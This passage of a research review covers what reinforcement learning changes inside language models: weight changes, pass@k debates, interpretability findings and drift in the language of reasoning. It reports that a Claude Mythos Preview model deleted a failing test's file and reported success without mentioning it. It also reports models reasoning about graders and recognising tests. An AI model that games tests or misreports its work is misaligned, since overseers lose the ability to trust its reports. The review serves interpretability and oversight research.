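Much of this was due to rounding. Developers usually store weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so a small enough change disappears when the weight is saved. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format and got models that performed identically but had changes throughout the network. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remeasured the published models with a test suited to bfloat16 and found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged, depending on the model. The lowest figures, both under 40%, came from two models that had trained for unusually long on a wide mix of tasks.

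Reinforcement learning makes small changes to many weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the visible changes tend to fall in the same parts of a given model whatever the data or algorithm, and that they mostly avoid the directions that contribute most to what each layer computes. Fine-tuning disturbs those directions much more. This is consistent with the model keeping its original structure. But Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every layer that were not confined to a few directions, and 14% of a model with hundreds of billions of weights is still tens of billions of weights. Nobody has shown how much the weights must change to alter a concept.

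### Does the training add abilities?

If reinforcement learning moves a model so little, it may only be making existing abilities more reliable. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, the model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If the starting model catches up with the trained one when k is large, training has mainly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

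Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on maths, programming and problems with pictures, before and after training. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though this test covered only two problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did enlarge the set of problems the trained model could solve.

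This result offers only limited reassurance about human concepts because, although a base model's methods presumably come from human text, pass@k doesn't distinguish familiar methods from strange ones. The base model uses the alien method from the earlier example in one of every thousand attempts, so it would use it at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. By this measure, the method is an existing ability, even if training then makes it the model's main way of working.

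The opposing case began with *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that a model trained for much longer could solve some problems that the starting model missed even with extensive sampling. They saw the largest gains where the starting model was weak and acknowledged losses elsewhere.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argued that pass@k overstates base models' ability in maths because they can guess. Answers in AIME, an American school competition, are integers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained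 with *DAPO* stayed ahead of its base model up to k = 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. On two easier sets, the base model could already solve most problems with correct reasoning, and on Minerva, training did not improve results.

Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand and found few. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems it solved, and for 5 of 6 from AIME. These samples are small, so guessing could still explain part of the gap on AIME. The judge in the newer study was a language model, which would probably reject reasoning it couldn't follow, so whatever the training added on AIME seems to have been recognisable mathematics.

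Several studies from late 2026 support the view that most of the gain comes from existing abilities. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answers, but wherever the two models ranked different next tokens highest, they used the trained model's token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the gain. A few tokens can redirect everything that follows, so training affects more than 4% of the text, but the base model could still write almost all of a successful solution by itself.

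Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 published models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Part of their improvement came from finishing before they ran out of tokens, and most of the rest came from more often solving problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that seemed to be of this kind and confirmed only 3.5% of them. For a later version of the *ProRL* model, the whole gain on physics at the token limit used in training came from finishing within that limit. But Yang gave each model only eight attempts, and all the starting models had already learned from the reasoning of stronger models.

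In other 2026 results, however, reinforcement learning increased the share of problems a model could solve when given many attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that training a model to check solutions made it more reliable but left the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) at about 57–59%. Training it to write solutions raised that share to about 73%.

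New abilities show up more clearly in programming than in maths, perhaps because it is hard to pass a set of tests by guessing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones in programming too. These studies also differ in their training recipes, length of training and starting models, and few vary one factor at a time.

In a small artificial language, researchers can see what a new ability consists of. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter, and made many of the problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the token limit. The pretrained model solved nothing on the two hardest levels in 1,024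 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, such as turning "bae" into "a" in one step. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could also have earned it, but they stayed rare. Fine-tuning on the model's successful answers produced many more invalid shortcuts, because it copied every step of an answer that was right by luck. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, also lowered the probability of steps that were common in failures.

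The same thing happened when Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. It solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. It also applied a shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly in seven of nine circuits. These shortcuts add to the methods the model already had, and a person who knows the rules can break each one into familiar steps. Reinforcement learning never reliably produced the shortcuts when the pretraining data rarely showed several reductions in a row, even when the data contained as many reductions overall.

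## What changes inside language models during reinforcement learning

The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues studied were visible in the steps the model wrote. Other changes may not appear there, so researchers also compare a model's internal features before and after reinforcement learning. They have mostly found that training strengthens or weakens features the model already had, but their methods are better at finding features that people already have names for than unfamiliar ones.

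### One dictionary for a whole training run

Sparse autoencoders number their features arbitrarily. If researchers train a new one at each stage of a run, feature 500 at one stage has nothing to do with feature 500 at the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this problem by training a single sparse autoencoder on activations from the whole run. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already tuned to follow instructions, on maths problems. They saved a copy every 50 steps up to step 600, which gave 13 checkpoints including the starting model. The dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once. Because it stayed the same throughout, they could measure how far each feature had drifted:

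Δ = (average activation at the last checkpoint) − (average activation in the starting model)

About ten features changed substantially, all of them gradually. Du and colleagues also trained separate dictionaries for other layers. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6, 0.017 at layer 20 and 0.060 at layer 27, the second-to-last point in a 28-layer model. Late layers are closest to the choice of the next token, so the pattern suggests that training mainly changed how the model writes its answers and had less effect on how it reads the problem. These figures are useful only for comparing layers, because the paper also reports drifts of up to 0.47 for single features at layer 27 in a similar run and doesn't explain the difference in scale.

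The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at the tokens on which it was most active. The strengthened features responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of blocks of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the starts of reasoning steps. The weakened ones responded to the things and units mentioned in a problem and to connecting text between steps. A weakened feature can still become active when it is relevant to a problem, so a lower average doesn't mean that the model has lost the concept. In a related model specialised in maths, some of the weakened features responded to garbled characters, stray Chinese or Japanese text and fragments of code, which are all signs of an answer going wrong.

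The same features tended to move in the same direction under four reinforcement learning algorithms, though only loosely (the average rank correlation was 0.42). The overall change also extended beyond the roughly ten features, since 28% of the features active in either the starting or the final model were active in only one of them.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the strengthened features affected the model's answers. They added the directions d of a set S of these features to the starting model's activations x at layer 27 while it was running:

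x′ = x + α · Σ d, summed over the features in S

Here α sets the strength of the change. Training rewarded only correct answers inside a particular wrapper, such as a box or a pair of tags, so they graded content and format separately.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with features added (α = 10) | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
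| Model after reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features worked as well as the training, and adding random directions did not. At α = 20 the model got almost nothing right. The abstract reports that this method recovers around 80% of the gain, but on these figures it recovers slightly more than 100%. The gain was almost entirely in format. The share of answers that were correct in any format rose by only 3.3 percentage points during training, well within the margin of error. The experiment therefore shows that a few features control how this model presents its answers, but it provides little evidence about how reinforcement learning changes reasoning, because the model's reasoning hardly improved during training.

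A longer run did improve the reasoning. Progress had stalled because the training schedule kept reducing the size of each update. When Du and colleagues restarted from that point and trained for another 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, accuracy, counting answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the model used the wrapper 98.3% of the time. Features connected with format changed first, and those connected with reasoning changed later. About 86% of the total strengthening took place in the first 50 steps.

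The researchers also searched for features that the model needs for arithmetic. They selected a small set that was active in the starting model's rare correct answers, responded more to hard maths than to trivial questions, grew stronger across several sets of problems and was prominent late in an answer. Deleting this set from the trained model reduced its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while deleting a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Without the arithmetic features, the model still wrote orderly steps but got the numbers wrong. Its performance on tests of logic and general knowledge barely changed.

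Holding these features at a fixed strength in the starting model raised its accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model, but faded as the answer went on in the starting model. Both models had the features, and training seems to have changed when the model used them. In this case, existing concepts gained influence over behaviour, whereas the usual worry about drift of use is that they lose it.

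Worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on the same kind of school maths from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. They also shifted the model's features in a direction partly similar to that of training. These similarities fit the evidence in the previous section that much of the gain from training comes from abilities the model already had. On harder problems, the examples helped much less, giving 45.2% accuracy compared with 61.4% after training.

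None of these tests directly shows whether reinforcement learning can create a new feature. Du and colleagues designed an artificial benchmark to test this, using target features known in advance, but they report no results from it in the paper or its appendix. They found the same kinds of strengthened formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their deletion tests on those models were inconclusive.

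### Rewards compared with imitation

A small drift is easier to interpret when compared with the drift from another kind of training. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers and no KL penalty. The other learned to imitate correct solutions written by a stronger model, through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and later with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

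They then trained a crosscoder on the original model and both trained copies together. A score compares the sizes of a feature's directions in the original model (d₀), the imitation model (d₁) and the reinforcement learning model (d₂). It measures how far the feature belongs to one of the three, here the last:

score = |d₂| / (|d₀| + |d₁| + |d₂|)

The size |d| of a direction is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. If all three sizes are equal, the score is one third, and the models share the feature equally. If the sizes are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.8, the score is 0.9, and the feature belongs almost entirely to the model trained by reinforcement learning.

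Imitation produced many features with high scores, far more than reinforcement learning did. Separate crosscoders, each comparing one trained model with the original, gave the same result. On their scale, 0.5 means the two models share a feature equally, 1 means only the trained model has it, and 0 means only the original does. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. Imitation also left a substantial number above 0.8 and some close to 0, which suggests that it removed old features as well as adding new ones. After reinforcement learning, very few features were close to 0 or 1.

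The models' behaviour is consistent with this. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a common-sense test fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after imitation training, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning adds or replaces few concepts, at least compared with imitation. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward. The imitation model learned from another model's writing, so some of its new features may reflect that model's style. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also 50 times that of the reinforcement learning model. The larger Qwen model had more features at the extremes than the smaller one, so results from small models may understate the changes in large ones.

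Shi and colleagues also reported that a model's new features stabilize early under imitation, while reinforcement learning keeps replacing the most distinctive ones. They divided each run into five stages, trained a crosscoder for each stage and compared the 50 most distinctive features. In the reinforcement learning run, these features hardly overlapped from one stage to the next until near the end. The evidence for this result is much weaker than for the first. Features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable, as Shi and colleagues pointed out, and the paper does not explain how they matched features across stages. If nearly all of a model's features are shared, the top 50 will also differ only slightly in distinctiveness, so small errors could change their ranking.

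Finally, they looked for features that explain why training on maths improved the models' answers to other kinds of question. They collected questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right, and found the features whose activation differed most between the two models. The same 50 features stood out on five tests in the smaller Qwen model, and 16 in the larger one. Switching these features off made the trained models fail on 14–46% of the questions they had got right. Amplifying them in the original models corrected 12.5–55.6% of the wrong answers.

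Part of this effect could come from simply disrupting the model. The original model had got every question in the sample wrong, so any change to its answers could only raise the score. Guessing among four options would get about 25% right, and the gains on a logic test not used to choose the features were 23–24%. Some of the other gains are too large for guessing to explain, but the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen features. Shi and colleagues also did not say what the 50 features represent. They avoided choosing features by the words that activate them, so the features may stand for something people would recognise, such as careful checking, or for something that has no name.

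### Stronger connections

Training can also change how information moves through a model, even if the features stay the same. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running total that later blocks take as input, so it is connected to every block after it.

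Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, estimated the importance of these connections in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a model before and after further training. The researchers estimated how much worse the model would become at predicting its own answer if one connection were missing:

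importance ≈ −(∇L · O)

O is the output that the connection carries, L is the prediction error, and ∇L is how fast the error changes with the receiving block's input. This approximation lets researchers score all connections at once instead of removing them one by one.

In the three pairs trained by GRPO or a similar method called PPO, the connections generally became stronger and varied more in strength. On one set of competition problems, the average strength rose by 7% in a DeepSeek model and 13% in a Mistral model when the researchers analysed the longest stretches of text. A measure of variety rose from 0.05 to 0.32 in the Mistral model, but only from 0.27 to 0.29 in the DeepSeek one. The exceptions occurred mostly when the researchers analysed only the beginning of each answer.

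The fourth pair used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and showed no consistent increase. Zhang and colleagues think the difference arises because GRPO and PPO train a model on answers it generates during training, which exposes it to more ways of solving each problem. The four pairs can't establish this because they also differ in starting models and training data.

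A stronger connection may carry the same concepts as before, so these results are compatible with the small drift in features that Du and Shi found. One would also expect them if training made a model use its existing concepts more, as with the arithmetic features. Zhang and colleagues analysed only problems that both models in a pair had solved, so their comparison would not include any unfamiliar method that reinforcement learning taught a model for problems it could not solve before.

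### New features in a model trained to use tools

Ordinary crosscoders may underestimate how many new features training creates. They learn to reconstruct the activations of two models at once, so a feature that both models share reduces the error more than a feature found in only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), using artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Crosscoders learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, and often missed some when the dictionary was small.

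Jiralerspong and Bricken proposed a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model. It recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than the ordinary crosscoder did, but it also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. When they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, it found several features for pro-China narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. The ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature of this sort.

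This weakens the evidence from low counts of new features, including the under 1% that Minder and colleagues reported for later training in general. The contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning is more reliable because Shi and colleagues used the same method for both. But if crosscoders tend to miss faint differences, they may miss more of the differences from reinforcement learning than from imitation.

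In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) applied the newer method to an agentic task. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to call tools, such as a function that splits a list. The features reserved for the trained model mostly responded to the fixed template of a tool call. A language model labelled them with phrases that describe ordinary human concepts, such as "using a tool with specific parameters".

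Strengthening just one of these features raised the share of prompts on which the model called a suitable tool by 65 percentage points, though the test used only 40 prompts. In one example, the model originally asked the user to say more about the task. With the feature strengthened, it instead made up a request to split a list of numbers and called the right tool for it. So the feature seems to push the model towards calling a tool, whether or not the user has asked for one.

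When Shportko and colleagues passed the original model's activations through the crosscoders, the model named a suitable tool 6.8% of the time on average, up from zero, but never produced the required format. This suggests that choosing a tool depends partly on features that both models share, and that the features specific to reinforcement learning mainly handle the format. The researchers did not claim that the original model was unable to use tools, because they had not tried a better prompt.

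The labels were also less reliable than they look. The researchers checked them against random text, much as Tigges and colleagues checked descriptions of neurons. Of the labels for the ten features most closely associated with tool use, four reached the researchers' threshold of 80%, and two scored exactly 50%, the score expected from guessing. One of these two features, labelled "retrieving info via unique identifiers", clearly separates tool use from ordinary text, but its label does not describe what activates it. The feature may represent an ordinary concept that the labelling model failed to guess, or one with no human name.

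The experiment also can't show how many features reinforcement learning added, because the researchers decided in advance what share of the dictionary to reserve for each model.

### What a dictionary can miss

Reinforcement learning probably does change formatting in short training runs, as studies have repeatedly found, since the change also appears in the models' answers. But sparse autoencoders also find formatting more easily than reasoning. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), the requirement that few features be active at once favours simple, stable patterns such as a particular cue word. Reasoning varies from one problem to the next and is harder to summarise with a few features. A feature that detects a cue word can therefore separate reasoning from other text without representing the reasoning. Strengthening that feature makes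 the model write the cue word more often, which can be mistaken for evidence that the feature controls reasoning.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a sparse autoencoder on answers that a Llama model had produced during GRPO. Some features separated high-reward answers from low-reward ones very well. But 99% of the high-reward answers had a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the others, and three surface cues alone (length, a box and a properly closed reasoning section) separated the two groups fairly well. Most of the apparent difference in reasoning came from whether the model had finished its answer.

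Dictionaries also leave a lot out. The one that Du and colleagues used failed to account for 52% of the variation in the starting model's activations. The unexplained part could include concepts that have no human name, as well as familiar concepts and noise. But the unexplained share rose only to 54% by the end of training, which is some evidence against a large hidden change. It would probably have risen further if reinforcement learning had created a lot of structure that the dictionary couldn't describe.

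These results are only partly reassuring, because both studies could have missed new concepts. Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so they would have missed a concept that the model uses only halfway through a solution. Shi and colleagues examined only a middle layer, whereas Du's results suggest that most of the change happens near the final layer. Shi and colleagues also trained their crosscoders on general web text and on reasoning written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1. If reinforcement learning gave a model an unusual concept that it used mainly in its own solutions, that text would have contained few examples for the crosscoder to learn from.

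The type of sparse autoencoder also affects which features researchers find. Du and colleagues compared several types and found that the directions of the most strengthened features had a similarity of about 0.30 between the types that allow few active features. Identical directions would score 1, and random ones about 0.05. The different types did not find exactly the same features, but they all showed formatting becoming stronger and content weaker.

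### Evidence from larger models

All the models in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the training was on school or competition maths. Du's main run lasted 600 steps, compared with more than 8,000 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model. If new concepts develop only after a model has exhausted its existing methods, these runs may have been too short to produce any.

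Anthropic has published some less systematic evidence from larger models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, reports that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios became more pronounced during training. According to the summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, features related to evaluation, including one for AI safety, became active more often as later training went on. A change in how the model views its situation matters much more than a change in paragraph breaks, but "this is a test" is still a human concept. The features explained only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour. The training after pretraining also combined several methods, so the change can't be attributed to outcome rewards alone.

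A case from Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, shows that even a concept with an obvious name can be missing from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. During training, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. According to its system card, Anthropic examined the model's activations with two methods. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for thinking about a grader, while an activation verbalizer found signs of reasoning about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the dictionary was too small to have learned the feature. It did not test whether thoughts about a grader had influenced the deletion.

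An activation verbalizer is a language model that turns an activation into a written description. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, train it together with a second model that has to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, so a description scores better if it preserves more of the activation's information. The method needs no fixed list of features, so it may help find concepts that such a list lacks. But the verbalizer writes in ordinary language, so a concept that people have no word for would get a familiar description, which could hide how it differs from familiar concepts, as the label "sentiment neuron" did.

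## How the language of reasoning changes under outcome rewards

In January 2025, DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose written reasoning sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through a problem. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly to a base model without first training it on worked examples, because the company suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and the answer were inside the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read.

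Little in the training kept the model's language from changing. The KL penalty had a β of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty soon stopped measuring the distance from the base model. DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, mostly English and Chinese. The model could use either language at any point, and a correct answer earned the same reward either way.

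For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company made two changes. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

The language reward was the proportion of words in the chain that were in the question's language, so a chain with 900 English words out of 1,000 would add 0.9 to the model's reward on an English question. To test its effect, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, while the mixing stayed stable with it. The reward left maths scores about the same and made coding scores slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people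 prefer reasoning they can read.

So the model could avoid most of the language mixing with little loss in performance, at least at that size. But the language reward only counts words, and an English word whose meaning has changed counts the same as one whose meaning hasn't. The reward would therefore not prevent the subtler kinds of drift described below.

Bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence without changing what they are talking about. In an example from *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025), a model works out in English that the least common multiple of 3, 4 and 5 is 60, switches to Chinese to list the multiples of 60 below 100, and returns to English for the answer. The idea of a multiple is the same in both languages.

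Wang and colleagues tested R1, several smaller models trained on its reasoning, and models from other companies. The models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and more on harder questions. In a 70-billion-parameter model, one measure of mixing, which is zero if the reasoning stays in one language, rose from 0.11 on elementary maths to 0.39 on college maths. The researchers then restricted the models' reasoning to a chosen script by blocking all other tokens. Accuracy improved when the script was Latin or Chinese, in some cases by as much as 110%. This suggests that the models benefit from reasoning in a language they know well, and that mixing languages doesn't itself help much.

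Wang and colleagues also converted the activations at intermediate layers directly into tokens. The mix of scripts in these tokens closely matched the mix in the models' written reasoning, with a consistent preference for the Latin alphabet. The models seem to switch towards the languages they already favour internally, which they learned from human text.

A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did something similar. According to its system card, the safety organisation Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, although they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

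### How much of the reasoning is illegible

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ (from the Qwen family) often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters in their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was notably easier to read. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning, and overall legibility was worse on harder questions.

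On Jose's scale, where a higher score means less legible reasoning, R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 scored 4.30 and QwQ scored 3.78. Smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning scored about 3.3. The gap between R1-Zero and R1 is surprisingly small, since DeepSeek had taken two separate measures to make R1 readable. The smaller models' lower scores might mean that imitation keeps reasoning more legible than rewards do, but their size could also explain part of the difference.

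Jose then tested whether the illegible text contributed to the models' accuracy, using a prefill experiment, in which the researcher writes the beginning of a model's response and the model completes it. Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and had the models answer without the rest. Accuracy fell by 53%, so the models evidently needed something in the removed text.

It's harder to say what the models needed from the odd words. The words might carry information that the model can interpret and people can't. Or the model might only need the extra computation, because it runs through all its layers once for every token it writes, whatever the token is. A fair comparison would remove equally long stretches of readable reasoning from similar points in a chain. Bronson Schoen, who has studied the language of OpenAI's models, points out that paraphrasing the illegible passages restored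 performance in some of Jose's tests, so ordinary words were apparently enough in those cases.

Jose considers several explanations, including hidden messages, leftovers from training and faults in the training process. GRPO makes leftovers likely because it reinforces a meaningless phrase in a correct solution as much as the steps that helped solve the problem.

### The vocabulary of o3

Some of the strangest published examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its chains of thought contain phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" and unexpected uses of "marinade", "parted" and "vantage". In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common on difficult science questions than in tests of the model's honesty, so they were not just a reaction to being tested for honesty.

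Much of this word salad seems to have come from the safety training OpenAI later gave o3, though people often treat it as the natural result of rewarding outcomes. The safety training included fine-tuning on the chain of thought itself. Schoen reports that the repeated phrases became much more common at that stage, which surprised the researchers. The model's reasoning was already unusual before then.

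A subtler change did occur while OpenAI was rewarding results. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) looks at versions of o3 from different points in this earlier training, searching for reasoning about possible graders or overseers outside the model's given scenario. Early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and more of the uses referred to an outside grader or overseer instead of something in the scenario.

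These changes in meaning are easy to miss because a phrase like "the scoreboard may check this" looks like normal English, unlike "disclaim disclaim illusions", which is obviously odd. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find the new terms. Someone who read a chain of thought from late in training with the earlier meanings in mind could misunderstand it without noticing, because every sentence would still make sense.

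The meaning of a proper name changed too. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed METR's tests to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that was not involved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that "Redwood" had become a loose term for topics related to deception, testing or alignment. In the five tests they focused on, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

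The words have drifted, in this report's sense, but their meanings are familiar. People call any vacuum cleaner a hoover, and could easily call an examiner a watcher. The idea that somebody might be checking one's work is an ordinary human concept. The counts show that the model wrote about this idea more as training went on, but not whether its internal representation of a grader matches ours.

### Is drift the normal result?

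In online discussions in 2026, researchers disagreed about whether o3 shows what outcome rewards do in general. The main participants were Schoen and two pseudonymous writers on language models, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist.

1a3orn argued that the odd language in open models' reasoning mostly copies human shorthand. The models use abbreviations that save no tokens, so pressure to be brief can't explain them. They also make errors typical of people typing in Chinese. Models don't type, so they probably learned these errors from human text.

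According to 1a3orn, the style of a model's reasoning depends mostly on the examples it learns from before reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore pass on a strange style by training a new model on an older one's reasoning, which may be how some of o3's vocabulary reached GPT-5. 1a3orn thought the repetitions made o3 worse and expected companies to have good commercial reasons to get rid of them. 1a3orn also suspected that researchers had published mainly the oddest examples. After another participant pointed to the word counts, 1a3orn accepted that the odd words were very common but kept that suspicion. 1a3orn found the new sense of "watchers" less impressive than the private languages that bored children make up in a few minutes.

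Schoen argued that the meanings of words drift unless something in training prevents it. Meanings also drift in people's private notes and in the speech of isolated communities. Schoen expected enough change to mislead a human reader, but not an alien language or endless repetition, and thought that developers could probably prevent it with little effort. Penalties for long answers may also make models compress their writing, but that is a separate effect, because a word's length and meaning can change independently.

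Schoen gave little weight to models whose reasoning is easy to read, because their developers may have trained them to write that way. Anthropic, for example, directly supervised the reasoning of earlier Claude models. It also accidentally exposed some of the later models' reasoning to graders, and newer models learned from the reasoning of older ones. DeepSeek had to intervene to make R1's reasoning more readable.

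Nostalgebraist considered o3 an outlier. Reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other model families is much closer to ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. Even R1-Zero, which was trained with a simple recipe and little concern for readability, seemed much easier to follow than o3 did before its safety training. Nostalgebraist thought that the readability of a chain of thought depended on the starting model and the details of training, and that the demands of harder tasks did not yet determine it. Nostalgebraist also doubted that Jose's high score for R1 reflected how the model normally reasons.

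The strongest objection to Schoen's claim was that no released model could count as evidence against it, because an illegible model would support it and a legible one could always have had undisclosed training to make it legible. This seems right, since companies rarely say what pressure they applied to the chain of thought. The claim can still be tested by training models under known conditions. Nostalgebraist's view needs the same kind of test, since the readable models on the list might all have had such pressure.

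The three views are closer than they sounded in the argument. None of the participants thought the repeated phrases were useful or expected models to write perfect prose without help. They disagreed about how often meanings shift when nobody intervenes and how much the starting point matters.

An experiment to separate the three views would start from one base model whose pretraining text contained no reasoning written by other AI systems. Researchers would reward only correct answers, with no penalty for length, and vary two things:

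- Before reinforcement learning, some copies would learn from readable worked examples, some from examples full of shorthand, and some from no examples at all.
- During reinforcement learning, half of each group would also earn a reward for readable reasoning.

Each combination would need several runs, because the language in a single run could drift by chance. The researchers would have to measure both how strange the language becomes and whether its words change meaning. They could ask people to define a word from its uses early in training, then check whether the definition still fits its uses at the end.

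If 1a3orn is right, the copies that began with readable examples should stay readable without a readability reward, and odd expressions should be traceable to the training text. If Schoen is right, meanings should shift in every group without that reward, including those that started from readable examples. Nostalgebraist would expect the results to depend heavily on the training recipe, and few runs to end up like o3.

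### Tests under known conditions

Two papers from October 2026 cover parts of this experiment. One tracks the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the word was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model was teaching itself to reflect.

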